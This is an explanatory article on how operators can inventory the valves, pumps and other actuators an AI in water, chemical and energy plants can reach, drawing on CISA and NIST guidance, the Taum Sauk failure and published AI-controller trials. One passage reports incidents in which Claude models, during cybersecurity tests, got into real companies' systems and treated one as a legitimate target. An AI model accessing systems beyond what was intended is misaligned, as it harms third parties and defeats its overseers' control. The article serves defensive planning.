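# Inventorying the physical actuators an infrastructure AI can reach

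## Control systems, actuators and why a list of devices is not enough

Computers start, stop and adjust the machinery in power stations, waterworks, railways and factories. Engineers call the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment operational technology (OT), as distinct from the information technology used in offices. Actuators are the OT devices that turn a command into a physical change, such as motorised valves, pumps, circuit breakers and heaters. Operators of these sites have begun adding AI to their OT, mostly to analyse data and advise staff, but sometimes to help control equipment. An operator who lets an AI issue commands needs an inventory of every actuator those commands could operate, including any missing from the site's drawings. Compiling that inventory requires some knowledge of how control systems fit together, most of which can be explained using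 a single tank of water.

### The control loop

A small waterworks might have a tank 4 metres deep. Customers draw water from it, a pump refills it from a well, and the operator wants to keep the water at 3 metres. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, describes this kind of arrangement as a control loop with three kinds of part. A sensor measures the depth and sends the measurement to a controller, an industrial computer that is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC) or a remote terminal unit (RTU). The controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, the target value of 3 metres, and calculates a command. The pump, which is the actuator, carries out the command and changes the depth, and the sensor measures again. Cycle times in control loops range from milliseconds to minutes.

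What the water does follows from a simple balance. If the pump delivers $q_{in}$ and customers take $q_{out}$, and the tank has floor area $A$, the depth $h$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{q_{in} - q_{out}}{A}.$$

Suppose a water tank has a floor of 50 square metres, a pump adds 100 cubic metres an hour and customers take 60. The water rises 0.8 metres an hour. If the pump fails to stop when the water reaches 3 metres, the tank is full to the rim 75 minutes later.

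The supervisory system, often called SCADA, sits above the controllers and consists of the software and screens that operators use to watch and command many of them at once. In one of NIST's examples, a control centre polls its field sites every 5 or 60 seconds and sends them new setpoints as required. An operator who changes the target depth from 3 to 3.2 starts the pump indirectly. The controller turns it on a moment later because the measured depth is now below the target. A measurement in one loop can also determine the setpoint of the next, so a number typed on one screen may pass through several controllers before any motor turns.

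Interlocks and safety systems can also keep a command from causing an accident. An interlock is logic or wiring that blocks or forces an action when a stated condition holds. For example, it might prevent the pump from starting while the well is too low. A safety system is separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state when the process passes a limit. On the tank, it might be a float switch at 3.8 metres with its own relay, which cuts power to the pump whatever the controller commands. Industrial safety systems typically have their own sensors, logic and actuators, and those actuators belong in an inventory too. Engineers traditionally kept safety systems physically separate from the ordinary controls, but NIST notes that some modern designs communicate with the control system or combine safety and control in one device.

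### Where AI sits in the hierarchy

Engineers commonly sort this equipment with the Purdue model, a scheme of numbered levels that runs from the machinery up to the head office. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies used it in December 2025 to show where AI is or might be in use. The table follows CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), with the tank added.

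| Purdue level | In the tank example | Example AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Depth sensor, pump | Supplying data to train predictive models or identify deviations |
| 1: local controllers | The PLC | Small pre-trained models on the controller, for detecting anomalies, balancing loads or maintaining a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA screens | Early warning of equipment faults from SCADA data |
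| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historian (the store of past readings) | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Planning and billing | Agents and large language models for business workflow; analysis of OT and IT data together |

Predictive machine learning is typically used at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. Most of the uses in the table move no equipment. The exceptions are at level 1, where balancing a load or holding a safe state means acting on the plant. CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them" and AI may not meet the timing that control requires. It adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety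 decisions".

The level at which software runs is a poor guide to what physical equipment it can control. An AI at level 3 with permission to change the tank's setpoint can control a pump at level 0. A planning program at level 4 can too, if the supervisory system loads its pumping schedule without anyone reviewing it.

### Why old sites lack full maps

An operator may know what is wired to what on a new site with good contractors, but this is less likely on an older one. OT stays in service for 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office computers, and NIST observes that owners extend or update an existing system far more often than they design a new one. Each extension can leave the drawings no longer matching the plant. Whoever wired a controller that has run for twenty years may well have left, and their reasons for any odd connections tend to be lost when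 they go.

The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri shows how far the drift can go. Its upper reservoir worked like a much larger version of the waterworks tank. Pumps filled it, a PLC used signals from level sensors to stop them, and operators ran the plant remotely from another power station. On 14 December 2005 the pumps overfilled the reservoir and the dike gave way. The owner, AmerenUE, commissioned the engineering firm Paul C. Rizzo Associates to produce the *Forensic Investigation and Root Cause Analysis*, and the firm examined the controls in early 2006.

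Three transmitters measured the water level for everyday control, and the last pump was to stop at an elevation of 1,594 feet. Two separate probes served as the emergency backup. They were designed to sit at 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 feet, below the lowest point of the reservoir wall at 1,597.0. Paul C. Rizzo Associates put the probes' actual heights that day at 1,597.4 and 1,597.7, so water would spill over the wall before it touched either one. Someone had also changed the program so that both probes, which were meant to work independently, had to be wet for 60 seconds before the pumps would stop. Meanwhile, the pipes that held the everyday transmitters had come loose and shifted, and the transmitters read about four feet low. Their highest reading that morning was 1,593.7 feet, just short of the stopping point. The water actually peaked at about 1,597.6, which on these figures was high enough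 to wet the lower probe but a tenth of a foot below the upper one. According to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials, the remaining pump ran until water had been overflowing for six or seven minutes. The flood injured five people.

The plant's records were incomplete and partly wrong. The state utility commission found no documentation of anyone resetting the probes, the Southeast Missourian reported; a company engineer thought staff had probably raised them because waves kept setting off false alarms. The construction report sent to the federal regulator in February 2005 described instrument supports different from the ones in the reservoir, and the regulator received a correct version only in February 2006, after the breach. An older error involved the gauge fixed to the reservoir wall, which staff had used for years to read the water level. The wall and gauge had sunk together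 by a foot, so the water was at 1,595 feet when the gauge read 1,596. When new instruments gave true elevations, the plant kept operating at 1,596 and lost half its design margin, Paul C. Rizzo Associates later calculated.

Those instruments and controls were about a year old, so a recent upgrade does not guarantee a good map. The case is limited as evidence because the failure came from the placement of the sensors and the logic behind them, not from a forgotten pump or valve. Still, someone working from the drawings could have listed every device correctly and been badly wrong about when the pumps would stop.

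### What the standard inventory records

The usual remedy for poor records is an asset inventory, a regularly updated list of a site's systems, hardware and software. The fullest recent official instructions for making one for OT are in CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), which the agency published that August with eight partners, and which is voluntary. It has five steps:

1. Define the scope and objectives: who is responsible, which sites and systems are in, and what counts as an asset.
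2. Identify the assets and collect their attributes, by physical inspection as well as by a survey of the network.
3. Create a taxonomy, sorting assets by criticality or function and recording how they communicate and depend on each other.
4. Manage and collect data, drawing on sources such as vendor manuals and maintenance records and keeping the result in a secure central database.
5. Manage the life cycle, with an inventory update whenever a device comes or goes, even in an emergency change.

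For the second step, CISA marks 14 attributes as high priority. Five describe how a device connects to the network: communication protocols, hostname, IP address, MAC address (the hardware address of a network card), and ports and services. Four identify the device by asset number, manufacturer, model and operating system. User accounts and logging cover who uses it and what traces they leave. The other three are physical location, criticality, and role or type.

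None of the 14 records the equipment that a device moves. Role or type comes closest, but its examples are an engineering workstation, a PLC, a historian, a network switch or router, and a hypervisor host (a machine that runs virtual computers). An entry that reads "PLC" in the pump house is correct but doesn't show whether the PLC runs one pump or thirty valves. That information would most naturally go in the free-text notes field, which CISA ranks as low priority.

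The fields suit the guidance's purpose, which is defending computers. The stated benefit of recording manufacturer, model and operating system is that each helps in finding known vulnerabilities. A disclaimer excludes OT safety from the guidance's scope, including any danger to people, property or the environment. The guidance does cover machinery, though. Its sample taxonomies for electricity and water include circuit breakers, pumps, chemical dosing systems and remote valves, and in the third step owners identify process dependencies such as control flows. An operator who did that thoroughly would have much of an actuator inventory.

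But CISA could not show what the result looks like. It drew up the samples in virtual working sessions with about 14 organisations, without inspecting a site. It stopped before the steps that connect assets to one another, because those require knowledge of a real plant's communication paths and dependencies. Each owner must therefore link controllers to machinery themselves, with no field for recording the link. Joint guidance from September 2025, discussed in a later section, asks for a broader "definitive record" of a site's OT.

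The omission matters most when an operator builds the list from the network, since many actuators are not on one. NIST distinguishes a fieldbus, where field devices share a digital link to the controller and can report on their own condition, from point-to-point wiring, where each device has its own wires back to the controller. A valve wired point-to-point opens when the controller's output card puts a voltage or current on the wire. The valve has no address and sends no messages, so a network survey finds the controller but not the valve. A PLC with two 16-channel output cards is one row in the inventory but may drive 32 actuators.

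Guidance written for AI comes a little closer to covering actuators. CISA tells operators to inventory AI components and "other components reliant on the AI". "Reliant" could be stretched to include the tank's pump, but the document gives no method for tracing that dependence through a controller and its wiring. NIST may add more guidance. Its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), which opened the revision of its OT guide in January 2026, proposed new or expanded guidance on AI and other technologies.

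### Granted authority, reach and physical effect

An operator who asks what an AI can do to the tank may mean any of three things, and the answers can differ widely. Suppose the AI is allowed to set the target depth anywhere between 2.5 and 3.5 metres, so that the pump runs when electricity is cheap. Its granted authority is permission to change one number, within that range, on one loop.

An AI's reach is every actuator that its commands could move by any route, permitted or not. An AI with permission to change only a tank's target depth could reach four actuators. The first is the main pump. The second is a transfer valve to a neighbouring tank, if a technician once added a line to the controller's program that opens the valve whenever the depth passes 3.3 metres. An AI that sets a target of 3.4 will open that valve without exceeding its permission, and whoever wrote the permission may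 never have heard of the valve. The third is a chlorine dosing pump, which might take its start signal from a contact on the main pump's motor starter. It would then run whenever the main pump does, with no trace of it in the controller's program. The fourth is the drain valve on the same output card, which nobody meant the AI to touch but which its account can open if the supervisory system grants write access by controller instead of by value.

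Least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs, would remove the AI's access to the drain valve. It would not stop the AI from moving the transfer valve or the dosing pump, because the AI moves both by doing its job.

Physical effect is what the water and machinery do after an actuator moves, and it depends on conditions that no equipment list contains. If the pump again fails to stop at 3 metres, this time with the float switch out of order, the outcome depends on how much water customers are drawing. During the day, when they draw 60 cubic metres an hour, the tank overflows after 75 minutes. At night, when they draw 10, it overflows after 33. On a hot afternoon when demand exceeds the pump's 100 cubic metres an hour, the level falls and the tank does not overflow. NIST notes that understanding such effects often requires OT experts to talk to experts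 in the physical process. An electrician can trace the wire that starts the pump, but estimating how long the operator has to stop it requires someone who knows the town's water use.

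## Establishing what the AI has been authorised to do

To start an actuator inventory, the operator lists every way the AI's output can become a command, because each one is a place to start tracing towards the machinery. Besides signals to a controller, the output could be advice on a screen, a maintenance request or a schedule that another program loads overnight, and any of these might end with the tank's pump running. CISA's advice to inventory AI components and whatever relies on them applies here, and the agency adds that operators should log those components' inputs and outputs. The log records only the routes the AI has used so far, so the operator also has to examine permissions and connections to find open routes that it has never taken.

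### Six kinds of authority

In a release about a chemical plant trial, the automation company Yokogawa (2022) divided plant AI into three types. The first proposes target values for operators to consult, the second enters the target values itself, and the third sets the output to the equipment, such as a valve position. An AI that only reads data has less authority than any of these, while one that can change controller programs or administer accounts and networks has more, because it can create commands that nobody listed. The table shows how the full range applies to the waterworks tank.

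| Authority | On the tank | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | The AI receives depth and flow readings | Network routes, firewall rules, accounts on the historian |
| Advising an operator | The AI suggests a target of 3.2 metres and a person types it in | Operating procedures, change records |
| Writing setpoints | The AI sends the 3.2 to the controller | Write permissions in the supervisory system, limits on each value |
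| Issuing direct commands | The AI starts the pump or opens the drain valve | The list of tools the AI can call, the outputs its interface exposes |
| Changing controller programs | The AI rewrites the rule that stops the pump at 3 metres | Accounts on engineering workstations, program change logs |
| Administering accounts and networks | The AI creates a login or opens a route to another controller | Administrator groups, firewall and switch logins, remote-access contracts |

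Read access is easy to leave off the list because it doesn't seem to move anything. CISA prefers arrangements that push data out of the OT network to the AI, so that the AI has no standing connection back in. If the AI instead logs in to collect readings, its account settings may be the only thing preventing it from writing. Readings can also lead to physical changes through people. In one of CISA's examples, a system with read-only access recommends downtime for equipment, and a pump stops if the maintenance crew agrees.

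When an AI is authorised only to advise, the operator needs to know who acts on the advice and how. Products of this kind are on sale. *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, published by Chemical Online in September 2026, announces four AI agents that detect production problems and help plant staff resolve them. CISA suggests putting such recommendations through the site's existing change management process, which records who approved what. The operator also needs to check whether software has taken over the person's part, such as a script someone wrote to copy the recommended value into the supervisory system each morning.

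For setpoints, the operator needs to know which values the AI's account can write, the limits on each, and which machine enforces those limits. If the AI's own software keeps the tank's target between 2.5 and 3.5 metres, a fault in that software removes the limit, whereas a limit in the controller stays in place. The account's permissions may also be broader than the task requires, as with the tank's drain valve.

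An AI built on a language model usually issues commands through tools, which are functions that the surrounding software lets the model call. Water Online's *Agentic AI Takes The Next Step In Addressing The Water Sector's Challenges* places governance in "the layer that controls the model's access to a utility's operational systems", so that layer's configuration is the natural place to find the list of tools. A tool called "start pump 1" is easy to inventory, but one that runs any script or sends any message is much harder because it can do whatever its account is permitted to do.

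An AI that can change a controller's program may be able to use every output on that controller, including outputs the present program ignores. It could also alter the plant's behaviour while leaving every actuator alone. At Taum Sauk, a program change to the backup probes altered the plant's behaviour without adding any device. CISA warns that when vendors are not open about their AI, owners can be unaware of functions that modify standard engineering workflows. An operator should therefore ask what AI features the engineering software has, as well as what AI the control room uses.

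Administrative authority is the easiest kind to overlook because it includes no explicit permission to operate an actuator. For example, a security tool that can isolate a network segment can cut a controller off from its operators, but the people compiling the inventory may never have thought of the tool as part of the control system.

If the AI logs in with the night shift's account, it has every permission the night shift has, and the log records its commands as the shift's. CISA advises operators to set up logging so that the AI's identity is distinct from those of users and machines. Until the AI has its own account, it is safest for the inventory to list everything the shared account can do.

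### AI built into vendors' devices

An operator may also own AI that it never decided to install. CISA reports that some OT devices now come with AI built in, and that the AI may need an internet connection to function. The agency mentions current products with models that predict how a power grid's frequency will behave. It expects increasingly sophisticated devices whose AI can do engineering work and modify control. A site could acquire an AI controller by replacing a worn-out device, without anyone discussing what the AI is authorised to do.

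CISA tells owners to demand the following from vendors:

- contract terms that require explicit details of the product's AI features;
- a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product, and an account of where its AI models come from and run;
- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
- a policy on the site's data, including where the vendor stores it and whether the vendor may train AI on it;
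- an answer on whether the product can run on the premises or without continuous access to the internet or the vendor's cloud;
- conditions for enabling and disabling AI features, with the operator in control of the switch.

None of these explicitly mentions which outputs the AI can write to, although "explicit details" could cover them. An operator making an actuator inventory would do well to address this in the contract, since sales descriptions seldom make it clear. Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune*, a 2026 product announcement for water and wastewater plants, describes the software as a learning layer that "works alongside existing controls" and optimises the plant's performance. That phrase could describe an AI that advises operators, writes setpoints or opens valves.

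### What deployed AI controllers could command

Robert M. Lee, who heads the OT security company Dragos, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (2026) that early adopters were moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop. He wrote that some were exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Dragos sells security for such sites, and the article gives no figures for how many have done this. Only a few published cases have enough detail to show what the AI could command.

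Google's data-centre cooling is a well-known early example of an AI being given direct control of physical equipment. From 2016, an AI recommended settings and staff put them into effect. The staff found this took too much effort and asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work. By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly, as Gamble and Gao reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors and sent back a set of actions, which the local control system checked against its own limits before carrying them out. Google deliberately restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and operators could return to the ordinary control rules at any time.

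Gamble and Gao do not list the pumps, fans or valves involved. They mention billions of potential actions, but this presumably counts combinations, and thirty on/off switches have more than a billion. Even within its limits, the AI amazed one operator by taking advantage of winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which saved energy.

A later project came closer to an actuator list. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI that controlled the chiller plants at a university and at a commercial complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI learned from the results of its actions, and it chose 12 values at a time, which included setpoints and commands to switch equipment on or off. A "facility configuration" stored the available actions and their constraints, so an operator could have read much of the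 AI's granted authority in one place. The building management system ran its own safety checks and could modify an action before passing it to the equipment. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the AI handed control back to the plant's existing rules when it had no safe action available.

Luo and colleagues call the AI's output "setpoint recommendations", although the building system was set up to accept them automatically. An operator who saw only that phrase might well classify the system as advisory.

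The project also used two sorts of limit, and only one of them belongs in a permission list. In simplified form they are

$$x \le a_t \le y \qquad \text{and} \qquad c(s_t, s_{t+1}, \dots) \le u.$$

The first keeps each command $a_t$ between fixed values $x$ and $y$, and software can check it before sending anything. The second concerns what the plant does next: $c$ might be the highest reading of one sensor over the coming period, and $u$ the most the owner will accept. Nobody can check that in advance without predicting the plant's behaviour. The AI made the prediction with a group of neural networks and used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. It discarded any action for which

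$$\mu + \alpha\sigma > u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ is the spread between the networks and $\alpha$ sets the margin of caution. Luo and colleagues considered it impossible to guarantee a hard limit of this second sort. On the waterworks tank, "set the target between 2.5 and 3.5 metres" is a limit on the command. "Never let the tank overflow" is a limit on the result, and an operator who writes it in the AI's instructions has stated a hope about the pump, the sensor and the town's water use.

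Yokogawa's trial had the shortest list of actuators. For 35 days in January and February 2022, its AI controlled a distillation column at a chemical plant in Japan then owned by JSR. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that the AI moved two valves. Operators had been setting them by hand because ordinary automatic control couldn't balance liquid level, product quality and energy use as the weather changed. The plant's interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment stayed in service, and operators could stop the AI and return to normal control. Several phoned a manager during the trial to ask whether they should, because the AI was using the valves in ways they had not thought of.

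Before the trial, the AI calculated valve settings and operators entered them. During the trial, the AI controlled the same valves directly, much as Google's AI had moved from advising to direct control. Each entry in the permission list therefore needs a date and has to be updated when the project enters a new stage. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant formally adopted the AI after it had run the column for almost a year.

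Staff at the plant say the AI works within plus or minus 5% of the target level. This appears to describe how steady the liquid level is, but an actuator inventory needs to record how far and how fast the AI may move each valve. Listing only two valves may also understate what the AI affected. The column's steam use fell by 40%, so the steam supply presumably had to adjust too, and it is not on the list of things the AI controlled.

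The same family of AI now runs in a much larger plant. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several AI agents were working at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas "directly and autonomously", according to the announcement carried by Oilfield Technology. Engineers trained the agents on a simulator, then introduced them to the unit one part at a time. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that the engineers left the plant's safety and interlock functions intact. In early results, the unit used 10–15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less power. Engineer Live identifies the unit but none of its valves or pumps, so the public knows less about what these agents can move than about the two-valve trial. Aramco and Yokogawa,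 however, must have a list of the outputs they connected. Because there are several agents, that list should show which outputs each one can write to.

A research system from September 2026 has a complete action list that still leaves its actuators unclear. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained an AI to defend a small industrial network with three supervisory computers and two controllers, each running a water tank. The AI sees six counts of network traffic, explains Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, and uses them to estimate how far an intruder has got. It then has seven options:

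- do nothing;
- reset one of the three supervisory computers (three options);
- reset one of the two tank processes (two options);
- reset all the supervisory computers and controllers at once.

The AI cannot choose a water level or open a named valve. It can restart a running process, and Le and Stadler acknowledge that a reset may temporarily disrupt operations. The action list does not cover what the pumps would do during a reset. They might stop, keep running or restart by themselves, depending on their wiring and the controller's start-up settings. A reset also renews a machine's credentials and changes its IP address, so the AI has some administrative authority too. At a real site, each reset would change an attribute that CISA tells owners to record for each device, making the inventory out of date.

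Le and Stadler tested the AI on an emulated network and left operational safety for future work. No live plant has given this AI such authority. But a site that bought something similar might list it as a security product and omit its power over the pumps from the inventory.

### Permissions on paper and connections in fact

A permission list records what people believe they have allowed. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models got into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the earliest incident dated from January, and that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests,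 knew of the open connection until a review in July.

Anthropic's first search also missed a set of records from tests in which the models had internet access. Staff found them in August while preparing material for an outside investigator. The company concluded that carefully checking every internet path before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to access. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company but assumed the company was a legitimate target, partly because the test network could reach it. An infrastructure AI with vague instructions might make the same assumption about a valve that its account can open.

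These incidents are poor evidence of how an AI would behave while running a waterworks, because the models had been ordered to break into something and lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. They are better evidence about the people in charge, who had a clear written statement of what the AI could reach and were wrong about it for months. Current AI can also operate industrial equipment. In an isolated laboratory run by the consulting firm Booz Allen, AI models navigated unfamiliar OT systems and moved physical equipment within minutes, Townsend reported in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026).

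At the waterworks, "the AI may change the target depth" is a claim for the operator to check. Someone can log in to a test system with the AI's account and see which other values the system will accept. They would need to read the controller's program to learn that a new target depth also opens the transfer valve, and trace the wiring to find the chlorine pump.

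## Finding actuators in drawings, controller programs and staff knowledge

Most sites keep several records of the same machinery. Process engineers drew the pipes, electricians drew the wiring, programmers named the variables, and whoever built the control-room screens often renamed everything. A command from an AI may start as a tag in the supervisory system and end at a motor. One record rarely covers that whole path, so the operator has to link the records for each device. The waterworks' transfer valve, which opens because of a line that a technician added to the controller's program, is a good device to practise on.

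### One valve under five names

The usual starting point is the piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID), a schematic of a plant's vessels, pipes, valves and instruments. It shows where a valve sits and what flows through it, but usually not which wire carries its control signal. The input/output list has one row for each signal the controller sends or receives, with the card and channel that carry it. Loop and wiring diagrams trace the signal from the card through terminals and relays to the device. The controller's project file, which engineers edit in the manufacturer's software, links the channel to a named variable and contains the rules for changing that variable. The supervisory system has its own tag database, in which each tag points to a controller variable.

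With invented names, the valve's trail might look like this:

| Record | Name for the valve | What the record adds | How the trail can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| P&ID | MOV-104 | Position on the pipe between the two tanks | A contractor added a motor to a hand valve, and the drawing still shows a handwheel |
| Input/output list | XY-104, open command | Card 2, channel 7 | The technician took a free channel, and the row still reads "spare" |
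| Wiring diagram | Relay K12 | The route from the card to the valve's motor | The relay has a second contact, which runs another device |
| Controller project file | `Xfer_Open`, at `%QX2.7` | The rule that opens the valve | The stored copy is older than the technician's change |
| Supervisory tag database | `TK1.XV.CMD` | The command a person or an AI could send | There is no tag, because only the controller's own rule opens the valve |

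In the address `%QX2.7`, Q stands for an output and X for a single on/off bit, and the numbers give its position.

An operator who searches the P&IDs for motorised valves will miss one that is drawn with a handwheel, and a search of the supervisory tags will miss any valve without a tag. The output cards are a safer place to start because their channels can be counted. A controller with two 16-channel cards has 32 outputs, and the inventory is unfinished until each output has either a named device or a terminal that somebody has confirmed is empty. Devices that take commands over a shared digital link need their own rows because they don't use up a channel.

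A count of channels can still miss actuators. If the relay's second contact starts a mixer in the neighbouring tank, channel 7 controls two machines. The chlorine dosing pump has no channel, but it should be on the wiring diagram for the main pump's motor starter if whoever connected it updated the diagram.

Engineers have long complained that changes to plants go unrecorded. Braun, Schloegl and Weyrich (2021), in *Automated data-driven creation of the Digital Twin of a brownfield plant*, write that small improvements to existing plants are usually documented poorly or not at all, and that engineers often change the control software on the spot by trial and error. They cite earlier studies, some about car factories, but don't count how many drawings are wrong. The inaccurate construction report at Taum Sauk is a specific example, but an operator can't estimate an error rate from one case.

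### What the controller program shows

Braun and colleagues start from the controller's code because, they argue, it is always up to date, since production would fail otherwise. That is a good reason to prefer the code to a drawing, but it applies only to the code running in the controller, and only to the parts that production needs. A copy on an engineer's laptop can be years old without stopping production, and the controller can keep evaluating a leftover rule for a machine that nobody uses any more. It makes sense to read the program out of the controller and compare it with the stored copy before relying on either.

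Besides the program, the project file contains a hardware configuration and a tag table. The hardware configuration lists the cards, which lim the number of directly wired outputs, and the tag table names the variables. The engineering software can usually produce a cross-reference list of every place where the program reads or writes each variable. For each output, the person making the inventory finds the statements that write to it, then works back through their conditions until reaching something the AI can change, such as a setpoint or a switch between manual and automatic.

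The tank shows where this can go wrong. Stripped to essentials, two lines of its program are:

```
Pump_Run  := Depth < Target;
Xfer_Open := Depth > 3.3;
```

The pump runs while the water is below the target, and the transfer valve opens when the water is above 3.3 metres. A search for everything that depends on `Target`, the value the AI may change, finds the pump and stops there. The line for the transfer valve doesn't mention the target. The connection between them is the water:

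$$\text{target} \to \text{pump} \Rightarrow \text{depth} \to \text{transfer valve}$$

The single arrows are links in the program and the double arrow is a link in the tank. A higher target keeps the pump running, so the depth rises past 3.3 metres and the valve opens. To find this chain, someone has to combine the links in the program with the physical links in the plant. The P&ID is useful even if its record of some valves is out of date, because it shows that the pump fills the tank whose depth the sensor measures.

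Some outputs have a channel and a name, but no statement in the program writes to them. They may be spares with nothing attached, or they may lead to a working device that people operate by other means. The tank's drain valve could be one of these if staff open it from a screen twice a year and no rule in the program mentions it. An AI with write access to the whole controller could open it too. A search can also miss a statement that writes to an output. Some programs set all 16 channels of a card at once by copying a single number to it, so a search for `%QX2.7` finds nothing even though the program sets that output in every cycle. Until somebody has checked the terminal, the inventory should list an apparently unused output as one that may move something.

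Another problem is that engineers can force values by hand, using the programming software to hold an input or output in a chosen state whatever the program calculates. A technician might force a value to keep the plant running with a broken sensor, then forget to clear it. If someone has forced the transfer valve shut, a test of the AI's reach will show that the valve doesn't move, and that result will be wrong once someone clears the force. A forced input can be more dangerous. Suppose the well's level sensor fails and a technician holds its signal at "full". The interlock that stops the pump when the well is low is still in the program, but it no longer works. Controllers differ in how they store forces, and a saved project file may not include them, so the list of active forces should come from the live controller.

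Software can do some of this reading. Braun and colleagues convert the controller's code into XML, a structured text format, then use fixed rules to extract the signals, the program blocks and the logical dependencies between them. They don't report a test of this step. They did test a later step, which works out where devices are, on a demonstration warehouse with 24 actuators and 37 sensors. They located 16 light sensors to within a few centimetres by comparing when the sensors switched with the tracked positions of moving carriers. They did not locate any of the actuators.

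*Multi-Agent Framework Leveraging Knowledge Graphs for Virtual Commissioning Models* (2026) follows a similar route for Siemens controllers. Its software exports the project to XML and extracts the tags, data blocks and program blocks, and the calls between them. It breaks down the sections of a program block, which Siemens calls networks, into their parts and the wires that join them. But it stores code written in two text-based languages whole, without analysing it in depth at that stage. If the technician wrote the transfer valve's rule in one of those languages, the extraction would keep the rule but not connect the depth reading to the valve.

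Language models can explain such code in conversation. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) presents an assistant for controller programmers that takes in information about the particular plant. Its tool access increases in steps from chat to deployment, and the engineer stays in control of any step with real-world effects. An operator who uses an assistant like this to compile the inventory should list the assistant there too, because at its highest level of access it can help put new code on a controller.

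### When the source code is gone

Control logic is often decades old, and Chang and Khan (2026) write in *Trace2ST* that owners can lose access to the source code because it disappears, survives only in compiled form, or is stored in a proprietary engineering tool. The controller still works because it needs only the compiled program. To find out what that program drives, an engineer can try to decode it or observe its inputs and outputs and infer the rules.

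Decoding is hard because compilation can hide names, variable declarations and the boundaries between program units. In *PLC-BinX*, Jia, Duan and colleagues (2026) built software that recovers functions from compiled programs for four controller platforms, none of them from Siemens. In a test on 2,431 files, it always identified the tools that had produced the file, but it was much worse at sorting programs into 22 categories by what they did. Its F1 score on that task, which combines missed and false answers, was 49%. Guessing among 22 equally common categories would be right less than 5% of the time, so the software does extract some information about what a program does. But even a correct category would not give the operator a list of output channels.

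Chang and Khan asked a language model, Claude, to rewrite programs from logs. They used 47 programs written by other people and recorded each for 4,000 cycles of a tenth of a second, or just under seven minutes. Claude received a condensed summary of the log and wrote a program. Software then checked the program up to three times by running it on the recorded inputs and returning the stretches where its outputs were wrong. Of the 47 rewritten programs, 43 reproduced their log exactly. On new random inputs, the rewritten programs matched the originals on every output in 94% of cycles on average.

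The errors were mostly in parts of the program that the recording didn't cover, such as a counter that never reached its limit or a starter that never started. Errors in these parts are the most harmful to an actuator inventory. On average, 18% of a program's outputs never changed during the recording, and a rewritten program can match such an output perfectly by always leaving it off. When Chang and Khan designed inputs to provoke rare behaviour, average agreement fell to 83%, and one program that had looked perfect, a pulse generator, fell to 13%. They then gave Claude one of these more demanding recordings for each of 31 programs with imperfect scores, and agreement on another demanding recording rose from 80% to 98%.

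That improvement would be difficult to repeat on a running plant, because testing the controller's response could mean overfilling a tank. An owner might be able to repeat it by running a copy of the compiled program on a spare controller. The logs could also be too sparse. Chang and Khan note that plants typically store one sample a second, whereas their controllers completed ten cycles in that time. On recordings from an industrial testbed with real controllers, however, the rewritten control rules accounted for more than 99% of the variation in measurements Claude had not been given.

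A more basic limitation is that Claude started with the names and types of every input and output, so the method can help explain when a known pump starts but can't find a pump that nobody logged. If the source is gone, an electrician can still trace the wires from each of the 32 channels on the output cards in the cabinet.

### Machine reading of diagrams and tags

A large site may have hundreds of P&IDs, most of them PDFs or paper, so software that can list the valves is appealing. Progress has been slow partly because companies keep their drawings confidential. Prasad and Mahapatra report in *SynthPID* (2026) that researchers share a single public test set of 12 diagrams, all from one nuclear reactor design. They trained a model on 665 artificial drawings, made by varying those 12 diagrams, and tested it on the originals. It scored 74 out of 100 for valves, 68 for pumps and 48 for miscellaneous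 components, on a scale that penalises both missed and false detections. Mistakes were concentrated where similar symbols were crowded together. The model could well do worse on an unfamiliar plant, because its training drawings were based on the test diagrams.

General-purpose language models now read tags very well but identify connections less reliably. In *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs*, Zhu, Duong and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on two diagrams, with 38 and 73 tagged items. When the model had to find the items and their connections in one step, it identified 86% and 78% of the items. In a two-step method, one copy of the model read only the tags, and another worked out the connections from the list of tags, a process description and a document of chemical engineering rules. This method found 100% and 99.7% of the items, but only 81% and 74% of the connections.

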